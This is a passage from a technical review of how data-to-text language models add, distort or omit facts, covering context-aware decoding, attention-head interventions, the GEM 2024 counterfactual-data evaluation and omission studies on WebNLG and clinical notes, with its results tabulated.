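score(y) = (1 + a) log p(y | input) − a log p(y | no input)

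Both probabilities also depend on the request and the text written so far. The constant *a* sets the strength of the correction, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Softmax turns the new scores back into probabilities proportional to p(y | input)^(1 + a) / p(y | no input)^a, so the method favours words that the input has made more likely.

In the invented example, the model gives "moderate" a probability of 0.45 and "severe" 0.55 with the record. Without it, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. At *a* = 1 the calculation is:

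| Word | With the record | Without the record | Squared, then divided | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 | 0.86 |
| severe | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34 | 0.14 |

The correct word now wins easily. With the weaker setting *a* = 0.5, its probability would be 0.69.

The method can also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose another patient's record says "severe", but the model reads it imperfectly and gives that word a probability of 0.60 with the record and 0.90 without it. "Moderate" gets 0.40 and 0.10. Ordinary greedy decoding would correctly write "severe". At *a* = 1, the probability of "severe" falls to 0.20, because the method treats the drop from 0.90 to 0.60 as evidence against the word.

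The formula also does not remove additions that are equally likely with and without the input. If a model has learned from divergent training texts to mention diabetes with a probability of 0.3 whatever the record contains, the formula gives (1 + a) log 0.3 − a log 0.3, which is still log 0.3. Another problem is that a model fine-tuned only on records has never had to write without one, so its probabilities when the input is missing may be a poor estimate of its stored knowledge.

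Shi and colleagues got their largest gains with models that had only general pretraining. On news summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, LLaMA 30B's score on an automatic factuality check rose from 76.8 to 87.8. They also tested models on questions with supplied passages. In some passages, a name had been replaced with another, and the model was supposed to repeat the new name. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

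| Model | Swapped passages, ordinary | Swapped passages, context-aware | Original passages, ordinary | Original passages, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

Context-aware decoding helped FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model whose training included the original questions, only a little on the swapped passages and lowered its score by three points on the unchanged ones. A model fine-tuned on a data-to-text task has also already learned to use the kind of input it receives, so the method would probably help it less than it helped LLaMA.

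Later methods try to apply the correction only where it is useful. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), for example, uses the model's attention to guide this choice. The correction can still harm answers that were already right, and *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this.

### Changing the heads directly

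Intervening on attention heads does not require computing a second set of probabilities without the input, but the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. Li, Chen and Tong tried to make Gemma give its stored answer despite a persuasive false passage. Switching off the single head whose removal helped most raised the probability of that answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Switching off three heads raised it to 0.24, but with ten it fell back to 0.14. Removing an early head changes what later heads receive, so a head that used to copy from the input may start to recall stored knowledge, or the reverse.

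Their method, JuICE, avoids this problem by running the model twice. Beforehand, it selects about five heads that have the desired effect with every type of conflict. The first run saves these heads' outputs on the unmodified prompt. The second run adds scaled versions of those outputs, so the correction does not depend on how the heads react to one another's changes. The table compares methods for making a model follow its input by their average percentage of correct answers on five tests, which use conflicting questions, proverbs and similar tasks.

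| Method | Gemma | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 45.0 | 34.9 | 43.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 47.4 | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 51.1 | 41.4 | 51.2 |
| Removing memory heads | 60.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| JuICE | 66.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

The averages include some failures. On questions about the history of science, context-aware decoding lowered Gemma's score from 29.9 to 16.9. Removing heads also needs enough examples to identify them. With four instead of 200, Llama 2's average was only 37.1, barely above ordinary decoding. The opposite intervention, removing context heads to strengthen stored knowledge, reduced Gemma's accuracy on plain factual questions from 78.1% to 61.2%. This confirms the concern that context heads also have other functions.

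Sun and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the copying attention heads and scaled down those of the late feed-forward layers whenever a combination of their two scores passed a threshold. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the resulting texts as somewhat more truthful.

Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of one of the methods. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of seven techniques on 11 models. The techniques included removing memory or context heads and two adaptive methods related to context-aware decoding. Each was tested on relevant inputs that contained the right answer, inputs that contradicted the model's stored answer, and irrelevant inputs. Most techniques could not handle all three well. Those that made a model more likely to follow conflicting inputs also tended to make it more vulnerable to irrelevant ones, and vice versa.

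That trade-off may matter less for a patient record, where every field should be correct and nearly all the information concerns the same patient. They also found that many techniques performed better on simple artificial statements than on realistic questions and documents. This is more troubling for patient records, because researchers have identified most context and memory heads using such artificial statements.

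## When models add facts: tests with true, swapped and invented data

The 2024 GEM shared task provides evidence on conflict between input and stored knowledge from whole texts written from data, rather than from short answers to questions. A shared task is a research competition in which every team runs its system on the same inputs, and GEM stands for Generation, Evaluation and Metrics. Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, describe the design, in which each input comes in three versions:

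| Version | Example | What a model may have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Barack Obama, birth year, 1961 | The same year |
| Counterfactual | Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961 | A different year, 1986 |
| Fictional | Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397 | Nothing about this person |

For the counterfactual version, the organisers replaced each name or value with a real one of the same type, such as one person with another or one date with another. For the fictional version, they had a language model invent the replacements. The relations, such as "birth year", stayed the same.

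A system that only arranged the given values into sentences should do equally well on all three versions. If stored knowledge interferes, the model should do worst on the counterfactual version, because only that version contradicts what it has learned. If unfamiliar names are the problem, the fictional version should be at least as hard. The most useful comparison is therefore between counterfactual and fictional inputs, since both contain combinations that no real text would include, but only the counterfactual ones involve people and places the model may have learned about.

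Scores on factual inputs are harder to interpret, because a model that writes Obama's birth year from memory also gets it right.

### Systems and ratings

Half of the inputs came from the 2020 WebNLG test set. The organisers built the other half from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using randomly chosen people and 74 relations. None of these relations appears in WebNLG under the same label. The organisers sampled 180 inputs for each version from each source, 30 of each size from two to seven triples. They left out single triples as too easy.

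At least two people rated each English text from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The "No-Additions" criterion required the text to contain "ONLY information from the table". Only about 15% of candidates passed the test with planted errors that qualified them as raters. Raters were told to compare the text with the input and ignore whether the text was true. A wrong date is also information that isn't in the table, so this score reflects distortions as well as additions.

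Sedoc, Mille and colleagues published the human ratings in October 2025 in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. The table shows the average No-Additions scores for English.

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and Command-R, prompted with similar examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned, describing a few triples at a time | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
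| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| Hand-written rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| Hand-written rules, then a fine-tuned T5 model that rephrases | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| GPT-4, prompted (WebNLG inputs only) | 5.82 | 5.29 | 5.73 |

Every system that uses a language model scored lower on counterfactual inputs than on factual ones, by 0.28 to 0.57 points. The purely rule-based system, which has no stored knowledge of the world, dropped by only 0.08. Another system also builds its sentences from a hand-written grammar but then rephrases them with a small language model, and it had the largest drop of all. The rephrasing is the likely cause, although the two systems' grammars also differ.

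Sedoc and colleagues tested whether the differences between systems were statistically significant, but didn't test the differences between versions. As a rough guide, a gap of about 0.25 between two systems was usually significant with the same number of texts, so drops of 0.4 or more are unlikely to be chance.

The number of errors behind such a drop is harder to determine. A fall of 0.5 in the average could mean that one text in twelve fell from 7, the top score, to 1, or that half of the texts lost one point. Interference therefore looks real but moderate, at least in these systems from early 2024.

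### Fine-tuning is not the obvious cause

Swapped facts lowered the scores of the prompted systems more than those of the fine-tuned ones, the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning for the task caused the interference. The prompted Mixtral system lost 0.55 points and the prompted GPT-4 system 0.53, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for the two systems built on fine-tuned Mistral.

The gap between fictional and counterfactual inputs, which is the better measure of interference, supports the same conclusion. It was 0.43 for the Mixtral system and 0.44 for GPT-4, but 0.23 for the plain fine-tuned Mistral. The other two fine-tuned 7B systems did worst on fictional inputs, which suggests trouble with unfamiliar names rather than interference.

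Even that pattern is inconsistent. The team that fine-tuned Llama 2 also made a Spanish version, which scored 5.78 on factual, 5.50 on counterfactual and 5.84 on fictional inputs, so invented names did not lower its score. Its training data may have helped, since GPT-4 wrote training texts for all three kinds of input. But the English version had the same kind of training and still lost 0.63 points on fictional data.

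These comparisons do not rule out fine-tuning as a cause either, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Mixtral, Command-R and GPT-4 are much larger than the fine-tuned models and have probably stored more facts that can interfere. The prompts for the Mixtral system included WebNLG examples with similar relations, so it too had examples of the task to imitate. A fine-tuned model ordered the triples before GPT-4 received them. Chat models such as GPT-4 have also had general instruction tuning, which can lower context reliance by itself. A fair test would run one model on all three versions of the data before and after fine-tuning for the task, but no team in the competition did this.

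For most systems, scores fell at least as much from factual to counterfactual inputs on the newly collected Wikidata data as on WebNLG. The Mixtral system, for example, lost 0.62 points on Wikidata and 0.47 on WebNLG. This does not fit the explanation that models scored well on WebNLG's factual inputs because they had memorised the test set, which had been online for more than three years.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

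Raters might mark down a text that says Lady Gaga was born in 1961 because it sounds wrong, whatever their instructions were. Such a bias should also lower the rule-based system's scores, but on average they barely moved. On Wikidata inputs alone, however, its score fell from 5.14 to 4.96 with swapped facts and 4.90 with invented ones. Interference can't explain those drops in a rule-based system, so differences of around 0.2 on a single set of inputs are weak evidence of it.

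People seem to let the quality of the prose affect their judgement of its content. Human ratings of the fine-tuned Mistral system's grammar fell by 0.39 on counterfactual inputs, almost as much as the ratings for additions. Either the sentences were less grammatical or the strange content made them seem so.

The organisers also had four language models rate the same texts. The models' grammar score barely changed (6.96 to 6.93), but their No-Additions score fell from 6.79 to 6.60. This supports a real effect on content, though a smaller one than in the human scores.

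However, language models are biased when they judge false statements. In a check of 50 answers reported in *Task Matters*, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the supplied passage recommended motor oil. The reference answer was "yes", but GPT-4o rejected an answer that followed the passage, because the advice was dangerous.

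Surprisingly, the human-written WebNLG reference texts scored 5.05 for No-Additions, below five of the seven systems, although human texts had always ranked in the first or second group in three earlier WebNLG competitions. Clumsy prose cannot fully explain the low score, because the rule-based system produced the least fluent texts of all and still got 5.41 on the same inputs. Some references may contain unsupported content, as the training texts for these tasks often do. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, who built the GPT-4 system, suspect in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (2025) that the guidelines reward a kind of fidelity and conciseness that differs from how people naturally write. Sedoc and colleagues add that raters may judge each text relative to the best ones they have seen, which now come from language models.

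Automatic scores would have been a worse guide than human ratings. On the Wikidata inputs, the fine-tuned Mistral system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 24.0 to 30.3 when the facts were swapped, but its No-Additions score from human raters fell from 5.48 to 5.08. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the reference texts they collected.

### Fine-tuning and prompting on unfamiliar graphs

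Swapped facts test whether a system resists what it knows. A different weakness of fine-tuned models is that they may cope badly with kinds of data that were missing from their training set. Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*, compared three ways of producing Russian descriptions of small graphs of facts:

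- They ran a model with 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on about 6,300 Russian WebNLG examples, and added Russian names for the entities and relations where Wikidata had them.
- They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with four similar examples and the same kind of Russian names.
- They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with four similar examples and sentences retrieved from the Russian Wikipedia.

For each of 150 graphs, three native speakers picked the texts closest to and farthest from the data, counting additions and omissions together. A system got three points for the closest text, one for the middle one and none for the farthest. The table shows each system's points as a share of the maximum. If the annotators had chosen at random, each system would have scored about 0.44.

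| Test graphs | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Prompted with Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, same kind as in training | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| WebNLG and KELM, with unseen entities or relations | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| New Wikidata graphs | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

KELM is another collection that pairs Wikidata facts with text. On familiar graphs the three methods were close, with fine-tuning slightly ahead. On the new graphs, which cover subjects such as airlines, chemicals and diseases, the fine-tuned model was clearly the least faithful.

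Size may account for much of this, since the prompted model had almost five times as many weights. The fine-tuned model also depended on Russian names, which Wikidata had for only 12% of the entities and relations in the new graphs. In the GEM ratings, by contrast, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B did well on relations it had not seen in training, scoring 5.48 on factual Wikidata inputs and 5.56 on WebNLG ones. Evidently, not all fine-tuned models fail on new data as the small one did.

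Another reason the automatic scores for the new graphs favour prompting is that Nikiforovskaya and colleagues made the reference texts by correcting their prompted system's outputs, so that system's texts overlap more with the references. The human ranking does not have this problem, because the annotators compared each text with the graph.

Adding Wikipedia sentences made the Russian more fluent but, on the new graphs, less faithful. The researchers attribute the better faithfulness to the Russian names in the ordinary prompts. That explanation fits the new graphs poorly, because few names were available there, yet prompting had its biggest lead. The retrieved sentences may have caused the problem. Entities without a Russian name in Wikidata rarely have a Russian Wikipedia article, so the search probably often returned sentences about something else, which the model could mix into its description.

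### Why describing data needs outside knowledge

*Task Matters* helps explain why interference in data-to-text generation might be moderate. The researchers first found questions that a model answered consistently. They then wrote passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

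They used the same passages in several tasks. In the simplest, the model only had to copy the sentence containing the answer. In another, it had to choose the right answer from four options, relying only on the passage. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, copying | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
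| Mistral 7B, answering | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, copying | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answering | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, copying | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, answering | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Contradictions barely affected copying but made answering much worse. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, lost about 31 points on the answering task when the passage was implausible. Contradictions also lowered scores when models were supposed to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, with GPT-5.2 falling from 89.2 to 33.7 when the contradiction was plausible. However, in an extra experiment on the wording of the instructions, Mistral answered better from contradicting passages (57.5) than from agreeing ones (44.8). This conflicts with the table, so the size of the effect for that model is uncertain.

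A description of a table needs words that the table does not contain. The judges' instructions in the GEM evaluation included a text about Marcus Aurelius based on five triples, one of which records that he was a student of Alexander of Cotiaeum. The text correctly calls him "he", although no triple gives his sex. It also says that he "supervised" Alexander, which reverses the relation. To turn a label such as "StudentOf" into a good English verb, a writer has to know what students and teachers do.

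Tense raises the same difficulty. When the input lists the Chinese astronaut Nie Haisheng's birth date and gives his occupation as fighter pilot, Mille and colleagues accept both "is a fighter pilot" and "was a fighter pilot". Only someone who knows about his career could choose between them. Writers also like to explain what a thing is, as in "the Roman camp of Vindobona", which helps the reader but adds a fact that isn't in the input.

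With real people and true data, stored knowledge usually gets these choices right. With swapped data, it may suggest a pronoun or description that clashes with the rest of the input, and with invented names, the model has to guess. The heart-failure record used earlier gives the patient's age but not their sex. A model that begins "A 71-year-old man" has added the patient's sex, perhaps only because English prose normally needs a noun there.

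Describing data therefore seems to lie somewhere between copying and answering from a passage. That would fit the moderate drops in the GEM ratings, but it is an inference, since *Task Matters* did not include a data-to-text task. *Task Matters* also acknowledges that "knowledge-free" is a loose label even for copying, because everything a language model does depends on what it has learned.

They also found that repeating a contradicting passage several times helped the models answer from it about as much as adding an explanation did, or more. Repetition would be easy to try with a patient record. However, the remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared most often, so repeating only part of a record could bias the text towards that part.

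### Why studies of conflict disagree

Published results on conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge range from models that often keep their stored answers to models that accept almost anything in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that many of these studies measured different situations. In one well-known experiment, models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. That experiment swapped a name in an existing passage but left other details that still fitted the original name. In another experiment, which used newly written passages that were consistent throughout, models followed the prompt about 96% of the time.

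Jeripity Venkata then gave five recent models one false sentence and a question in four settings. In one, the sentence just came before the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The other two included an instruction about which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the sentence.

| Model | Sentence, then question | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
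|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The instruction had the largest effect. A data-to-text system normally has no earlier answer to stay consistent with and can be told to use only the data, so these results suggest that a current model will rarely replace a clearly stated value with one memorized in training. The small instruction-tuned models in *Rewired or Gated?* rejected most one-sentence falsehoods, but they had no instruction to trust the prompt.

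The perfect scores are harder to reconcile with *Task Matters*, where even GPT-5.2 struggled to answer from passages it was told to rely on. The tasks may explain the difference. Jeripity Venkata's sentences state the answer outright, as in "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", so the model only has to repeat a name. The multiple-choice questions could require some interpretation of a longer passage. Data-to-text generation involves both, since the model can copy most values but must write the sentences around them itself.

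Models are also more likely to accept a false fact when they know the true one less well. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false one for 85% of the most obscure subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and for 54% of the most famous. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 95% and 71%. The GEM results mix famous and obscure names, which could dilute the effect of interference. Sorting the counterfactual inputs by how well known their subjects are would test for interference more precisely. Other researchers could try this, since the organisers have released half of the ratings.

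Even a model that always gives the answer in the document may add facts. Jeripity Venkata's scoring only checked which answer appeared in the response. A reply that named David Nutter and then credited him with three other films that don't exist would have counted as following the document, whereas a GEM rater should have marked it down.

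## How facts from the input are distorted or left out

A model can misstate or omit a fact from its input even when nothing in its stored knowledge contradicts that fact. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GEM comparison of factual, swapped and invented data with nine newer open-weight models. The triples covered local Czech and Slovak subjects, and the models described them in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge model rated the texts' faithfulness at an average of 4.49 out of 5 on factual data and 4.44 on swapped data. Even this small gap may not be real, because the judge's scores were higher than those of human annotators by 0.35 points on factual data but by only 0.16 on swapped data.

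Model size made a far larger difference. According to the judge, at most 0.5% of the texts from the two largest models lacked a fact, compared with 7% to 10% for the three smallest. The small models also linked the right names with the wrong relation in 4% to 6% of their texts. They left out facts about as often from data they had classified as true (9.7%) as from data they had classified as counterfactual (8.1%), so conflict with stored knowledge can't explain most of these omissions. Such conflict does explain some distortions. For example, Llama 4 Scout dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, the true year, although the year in the input was 2013.

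### Losing a fact without a conflict

One possible cause is weak encoding. The vector for "ramipril" may contain little information that distinguishes the drug from others, so the model has little basis for giving that name a high probability when it writes.

A long record creates a further difficulty, because the attention weights of a head sum to 1. If a head scores the relevant token 5 points above each of the others, that token receives 60% of the attention after the softmax when the record has 100 tokens, but only 1.5% when it has 10,000. Trained models can compensate with larger score differences, but they have to learn to do so.

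The model can also miscopy names and numbers. A tokeniser splits rare names and long numbers into several pieces, and the model has to reproduce all of them in order. If it copies each piece correctly 98% of the time, a name with six pieces comes out intact only 89% of the time.

A model can also learn to leave out facts in the same way it learns to add them. If doctors mention a normal potassium value in only 20% of their texts, a model trained on those texts will usually omit it under greedy decoding. Human writers often depart from their data even in simple tasks. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) reports scores that imply that about 40% of a sample of human-written restaurant descriptions from E2E left something out or added something.

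Direct evidence exists mainly for weak encoding and for length. The case for broken copying and learned skipping is more indirect.

### BART and T5 on familiar and unfamiliar graphs

In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) fine-tuned two encoder-decoder models, BART (400 million weights) and T5 (60 million), on WebNLG. WebNLG's reference texts are meant to express every fact in the input, so the models had little opportunity to learn to leave facts out. The researchers put the triples in a single sequence without markers between them, which may have made it harder for the models to tell where one fact ended and the next began.

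BART produced 71,644 distinct texts from 16,657 WebNLG graphs and 6,000 KELM graphs, with the triples of each graph given in up to six different orders. Software flagged texts in which an entity (a name, place, date or number from the input) seemed to be missing. Three students then checked all the flagged WebNLG texts and a sample of the flagged KELM texts by hand, 12,886 in total.

| Input graphs | Texts | Flagged by software | Checked texts with an omission | Checked texts with a distortion |
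|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, training set | 35,373 | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| WebNLG, development set | 4,534 | 15% | 26% | 15% |
| WebNLG, test set | 6,367 | 54% | 62% | 74% |
| KELM | 25,370 | 93% | 81% | 97% |

The two right-hand columns overstate how common the errors are, because the students only saw texts that the software had flagged. Of all texts, 4% had confirmed omissions on the training graphs and 34% on the test graphs, some of which cover subjects missing from the training set. These are minimum figures, since the software overlooked some omissions. If the KELM sample is typical, about 75% of all KELM texts had an omission. T5 showed the same pattern, although nobody checked its texts by hand. The software flagged 19% of them on training graphs, 37% on test graphs and 72% on KELM.

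These rates are high even for models of that generation. BART's output overlapped less with the reference texts than did the output of WebNLG competition entries that used BART with extra pretraining, so a better-trained system would probably lose fewer facts.

BART wrote "Olgaondarev" for Olga Bondareva, 1777539 for 177539.0 and "Lionsburg" for Lionsgate. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain "Olgaondarev", so this error looks like a copying failure, which fits the split-token explanation. The cause of "St Louis, Mississippi" for St. Louis, Missouri is less clear, because the model replaced one familiar name with another.

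### Looking for the loss in the encoder

Faille and colleagues first checked whether the decoding rule caused the errors. They generated texts from 500 test graphs with greedy decoding, beam search (which keeps several candidate texts at each step) and two kinds of sampling, and annotated all 2,000 texts by hand. The average overlap between two methods (the entities affected under both, divided by those affected under either) was 0.53 to 0.63 for omissions and 0.69 to 0.81 for distortions, so the methods mostly failed on the same entities. An unlucky choice of token is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison doesn't show whether the encoder or the decoder is responsible, because all four methods use the same probabilities, which both parts help to produce.

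They therefore examined the encoder's output with two probes, which are tests of whether internal vectors contain a given piece of information. For the simpler probe, they replaced one entity in the input with a symbol for an unknown word and measured how much the encoder's output changed:

sim(g, g′) = cos( mean(g), mean(g′) )

Here *g* stands for the encoder's vectors for the original graph and *g′* for its vectors after the replacement. If the encoder represented an entity only weakly, replacing it should change the vectors little, and the similarity should stay high. Among graphs with an omission, the similarity was higher for the omitted entity than for the mentioned ones in 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. On WebNLG subjects absent from training, the figure was only 52%. For distortions it was 44% overall, so this probe gave no evidence that the encoder represented distorted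 entities more weakly. With T5 and automatic labels, the figure reached 89%.

Part of the 68% may reflect an entity's role in the graph, which would confound the test. An entity that is the subject of five triples leaves a larger gap than one that occurs once, and a model can hardly describe the graph without naming that subject.

The other probe is a small neural network that receives the encoder's averaged output and one entity, and predicts whether the text will state that entity correctly. Its F1 score was 0.69 for detecting omissions, 0.79 for distortions and 0.82 for both together. Several controls support the result:

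- When the researchers shuffled the training labels, the probe fell to chance, so it had not simply memorised its examples.
- With random weights in the BART encoder, it also fell to chance, so the identity of the words was not enough.
- On entities that BART mentioned in some texts and omitted in others, the F1 score was 0.81, so the probe had learned more than a list of difficult names.
- A probe trained to recognise entities that were not in the input at all scored 0.97.

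The last result suggests that an omitted entity leaves some trace in the encoder, since complete absence was much easier to detect. A probe trained on omissions also failed on distortions, and vice versa, so a distortion doesn't seem to be just a milder omission.

All this evidence is correlational, as Faille and colleagues acknowledge. The probes show that the encoder's output differs when the generated text omits an entity. To show that this difference causes the omission, someone would have to strengthen the weak vectors and see whether the entity reappears in the text.

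Simple properties of the data predicted distortions better than omissions. A logistic regression with 12 features, including an entity's length, its type and its frequency in the training set, reached an F1 score of 0.59 for distortions but only 0.37 for omissions. The most useful features for distortions were where the entity first appeared in the input, how often it appeared, whether it was a subject or an object, and how many triples the input had. The number of characters was not among them, which is mild evidence against split tokens as the main cause of distortions.

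Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on current models. Most of them are decoder-only, so they can use the record's vectors at every layer as they write, whereas the decoder in BART or T5 only receives the encoder's final output. A weak final vector may therefore matter less. The closest recent work is *Grounding Probes* (2026), in which a separate model reads the input and the finished text, and a simple classifier uses that model's internal vectors to find unsupported content. On data-to-text responses, the classifier ranked a text with such content above one without it 86% to 88% of the time. The method doesn't test for omissions, and it reveals little about what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

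### Longer inputs and chunking

WebNLG inputs have at most seven triples, far fewer facts than a patient record contains. In *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) collected inputs with 8 to 69 triples about people and cities. Two language models scored the texts generated from 21 of these inputs, using the same No-Omissions and No-Additions criteria as the GEM raters. Scores for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B fell only moderately as the inputs grew, while those for smaller models fell more. One of the smaller models was a Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on WebNLG, so every test input was longer than any it was fine-tuned on.

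The large models were better at including all the facts in the input than at avoiding additions. Their texts were also long, averaging 262 to 315 words in English, compared with 191 for a human writer working from the same triples. However, the judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models under test, and a model from the maker of GPT-4.1. The judges also seemed to favour texts by language models when scoring fluency.

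Clinical notes are longer still, and smaller models lose much more of them. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) asked models to reword notes from MIMIC, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. Rewording a note doesn't require choosing what to include, so in principle every fact should remain. Another model, Gemini 2.5, split a sample of the notes into single facts and measured the new versions' precision and recall against the originals. The table covers notes of more than 2,000 words, and its last column is calculated from the precision and the number of facts.

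| Model and method | Precision | Recall | Facts in new note | Unsupported facts, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole note | 0.90 | 0.31 | 101 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 297 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B, whole note | 0.96 | 0.72 | 186 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 | 251 | 16 |

When given whole notes, Llama lost more than two thirds of the facts. Splitting the notes into chunks recovered most of them. Mistral lost fewer facts with whole notes and gained little from chunking. Input length evidently affects models of similar size very differently.

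A separate test that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement supports the finding. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on original or reworded notes. Rewording made no clear difference to predictions of death in hospital or readmission, which depend on a patient's overall condition. But scores for predicting detailed diagnosis codes fell by 4% to 10%, and chunking recovered much of that loss. Liu and colleagues also found distortions in the reworded notes, such as blood pressure values presented as breathing rates.

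These models were prompted, not fine-tuned, and the input was prose. A fine-tuned model that reads a long table might behave differently.

### The format of the record

A model can also find the same facts more or less easily depending on how software linearises them. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested four formats on the records of 200 simulated patients. The models had to list each patient's current drugs and ignore past ones. The table shows recall, here the percentage of current drugs that a model listed.

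| Model | JSON | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8B | 59.3 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.8 | 83.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 87.4 |

For Mistral, switching from JSON to sentences reduced the share of missed drugs from a third to a tenth, but the largest model did best with JSON. Omissions were generally more common than additions, with precision higher than recall in 15 of the 16 combinations and equal to it in the other. The smaller models seldom listed more than about 7 to 10 drugs even when a patient took more, so patients with the longest lists were the most likely to have a drug left out.

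The sentences may have worked better for reasons other than being prose. Their format put the current drugs first, under a heading that identified them as current, so the software had already done part of the task. For 13 patients, the JSON records were also longer than Mistral could properly handle. The output was a list of names, which is simpler than a description, so the size of the effect may not carry over to full texts.

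### Fewer omissions, more additions

Chunking improved recall in the clinical notes but also introduced errors. Llama's new notes contained almost three times as many supported facts and about four times as many unsupported ones. A chunk can begin after the sentence that names the diagnosis or date, and the model may then invent a plausible one. Whether developers would choose chunking therefore depends on whether they look only at omissions or only at precision.

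Changes that reduce content errors can also increase omissions. In *Well structured input data helps LLMs*, Reiter describes experiments by his student Barkavi Sundararajan on tables from ToTTo. In one of them, the names, parties and vote shares of four Senate candidates formed a single string of text, and Llama 2 responded with general remarks about the election. When she gave each candidate a separate entry with labelled fields, the model summarised the result accurately. Across her test set, such changes reduced content errors by 52% for the 7B model and 76% for the 13B model, but omissions increased. Reiter says the cause is unclear. One possibility is that the models made fewer vague or speculative statements and so covered less of the table.

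Model size can have a similar effect. In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) compared twelve fine-tuned models on five datasets using automatic metrics. Larger models conveyed more of the input but could be less faithful to it, while smaller models performed better when the training texts diverged from their inputs. This may be because larger models are better at learning whatever their reference texts contain, including claims the input doesn't support.

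The trade-off can be avoided. In Pator's experiment, changing the format from JSON to sentences improved both precision and recall for Mistral. The largest models that Kochelka and colleagues tested made fewer errors of both kinds than the small ones. When Adams and colleagues rewrote their divergent training texts, the fine-tuned model included more supported terms and far fewer unsupported ones. A trade-off is likely when a change mainly affects how much a model writes, and less likely when it makes the facts easier to find or the training texts more accurate.

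### Why checkers miss omissions

A reader can check a generated sentence by looking for its support in the input, but finding omissions requires looking for each input fact in the text. For a three-sentence summary of a record with 200 fields, the reader has to make 200 searches instead of three, and must also decide which fields the summary needed to include.

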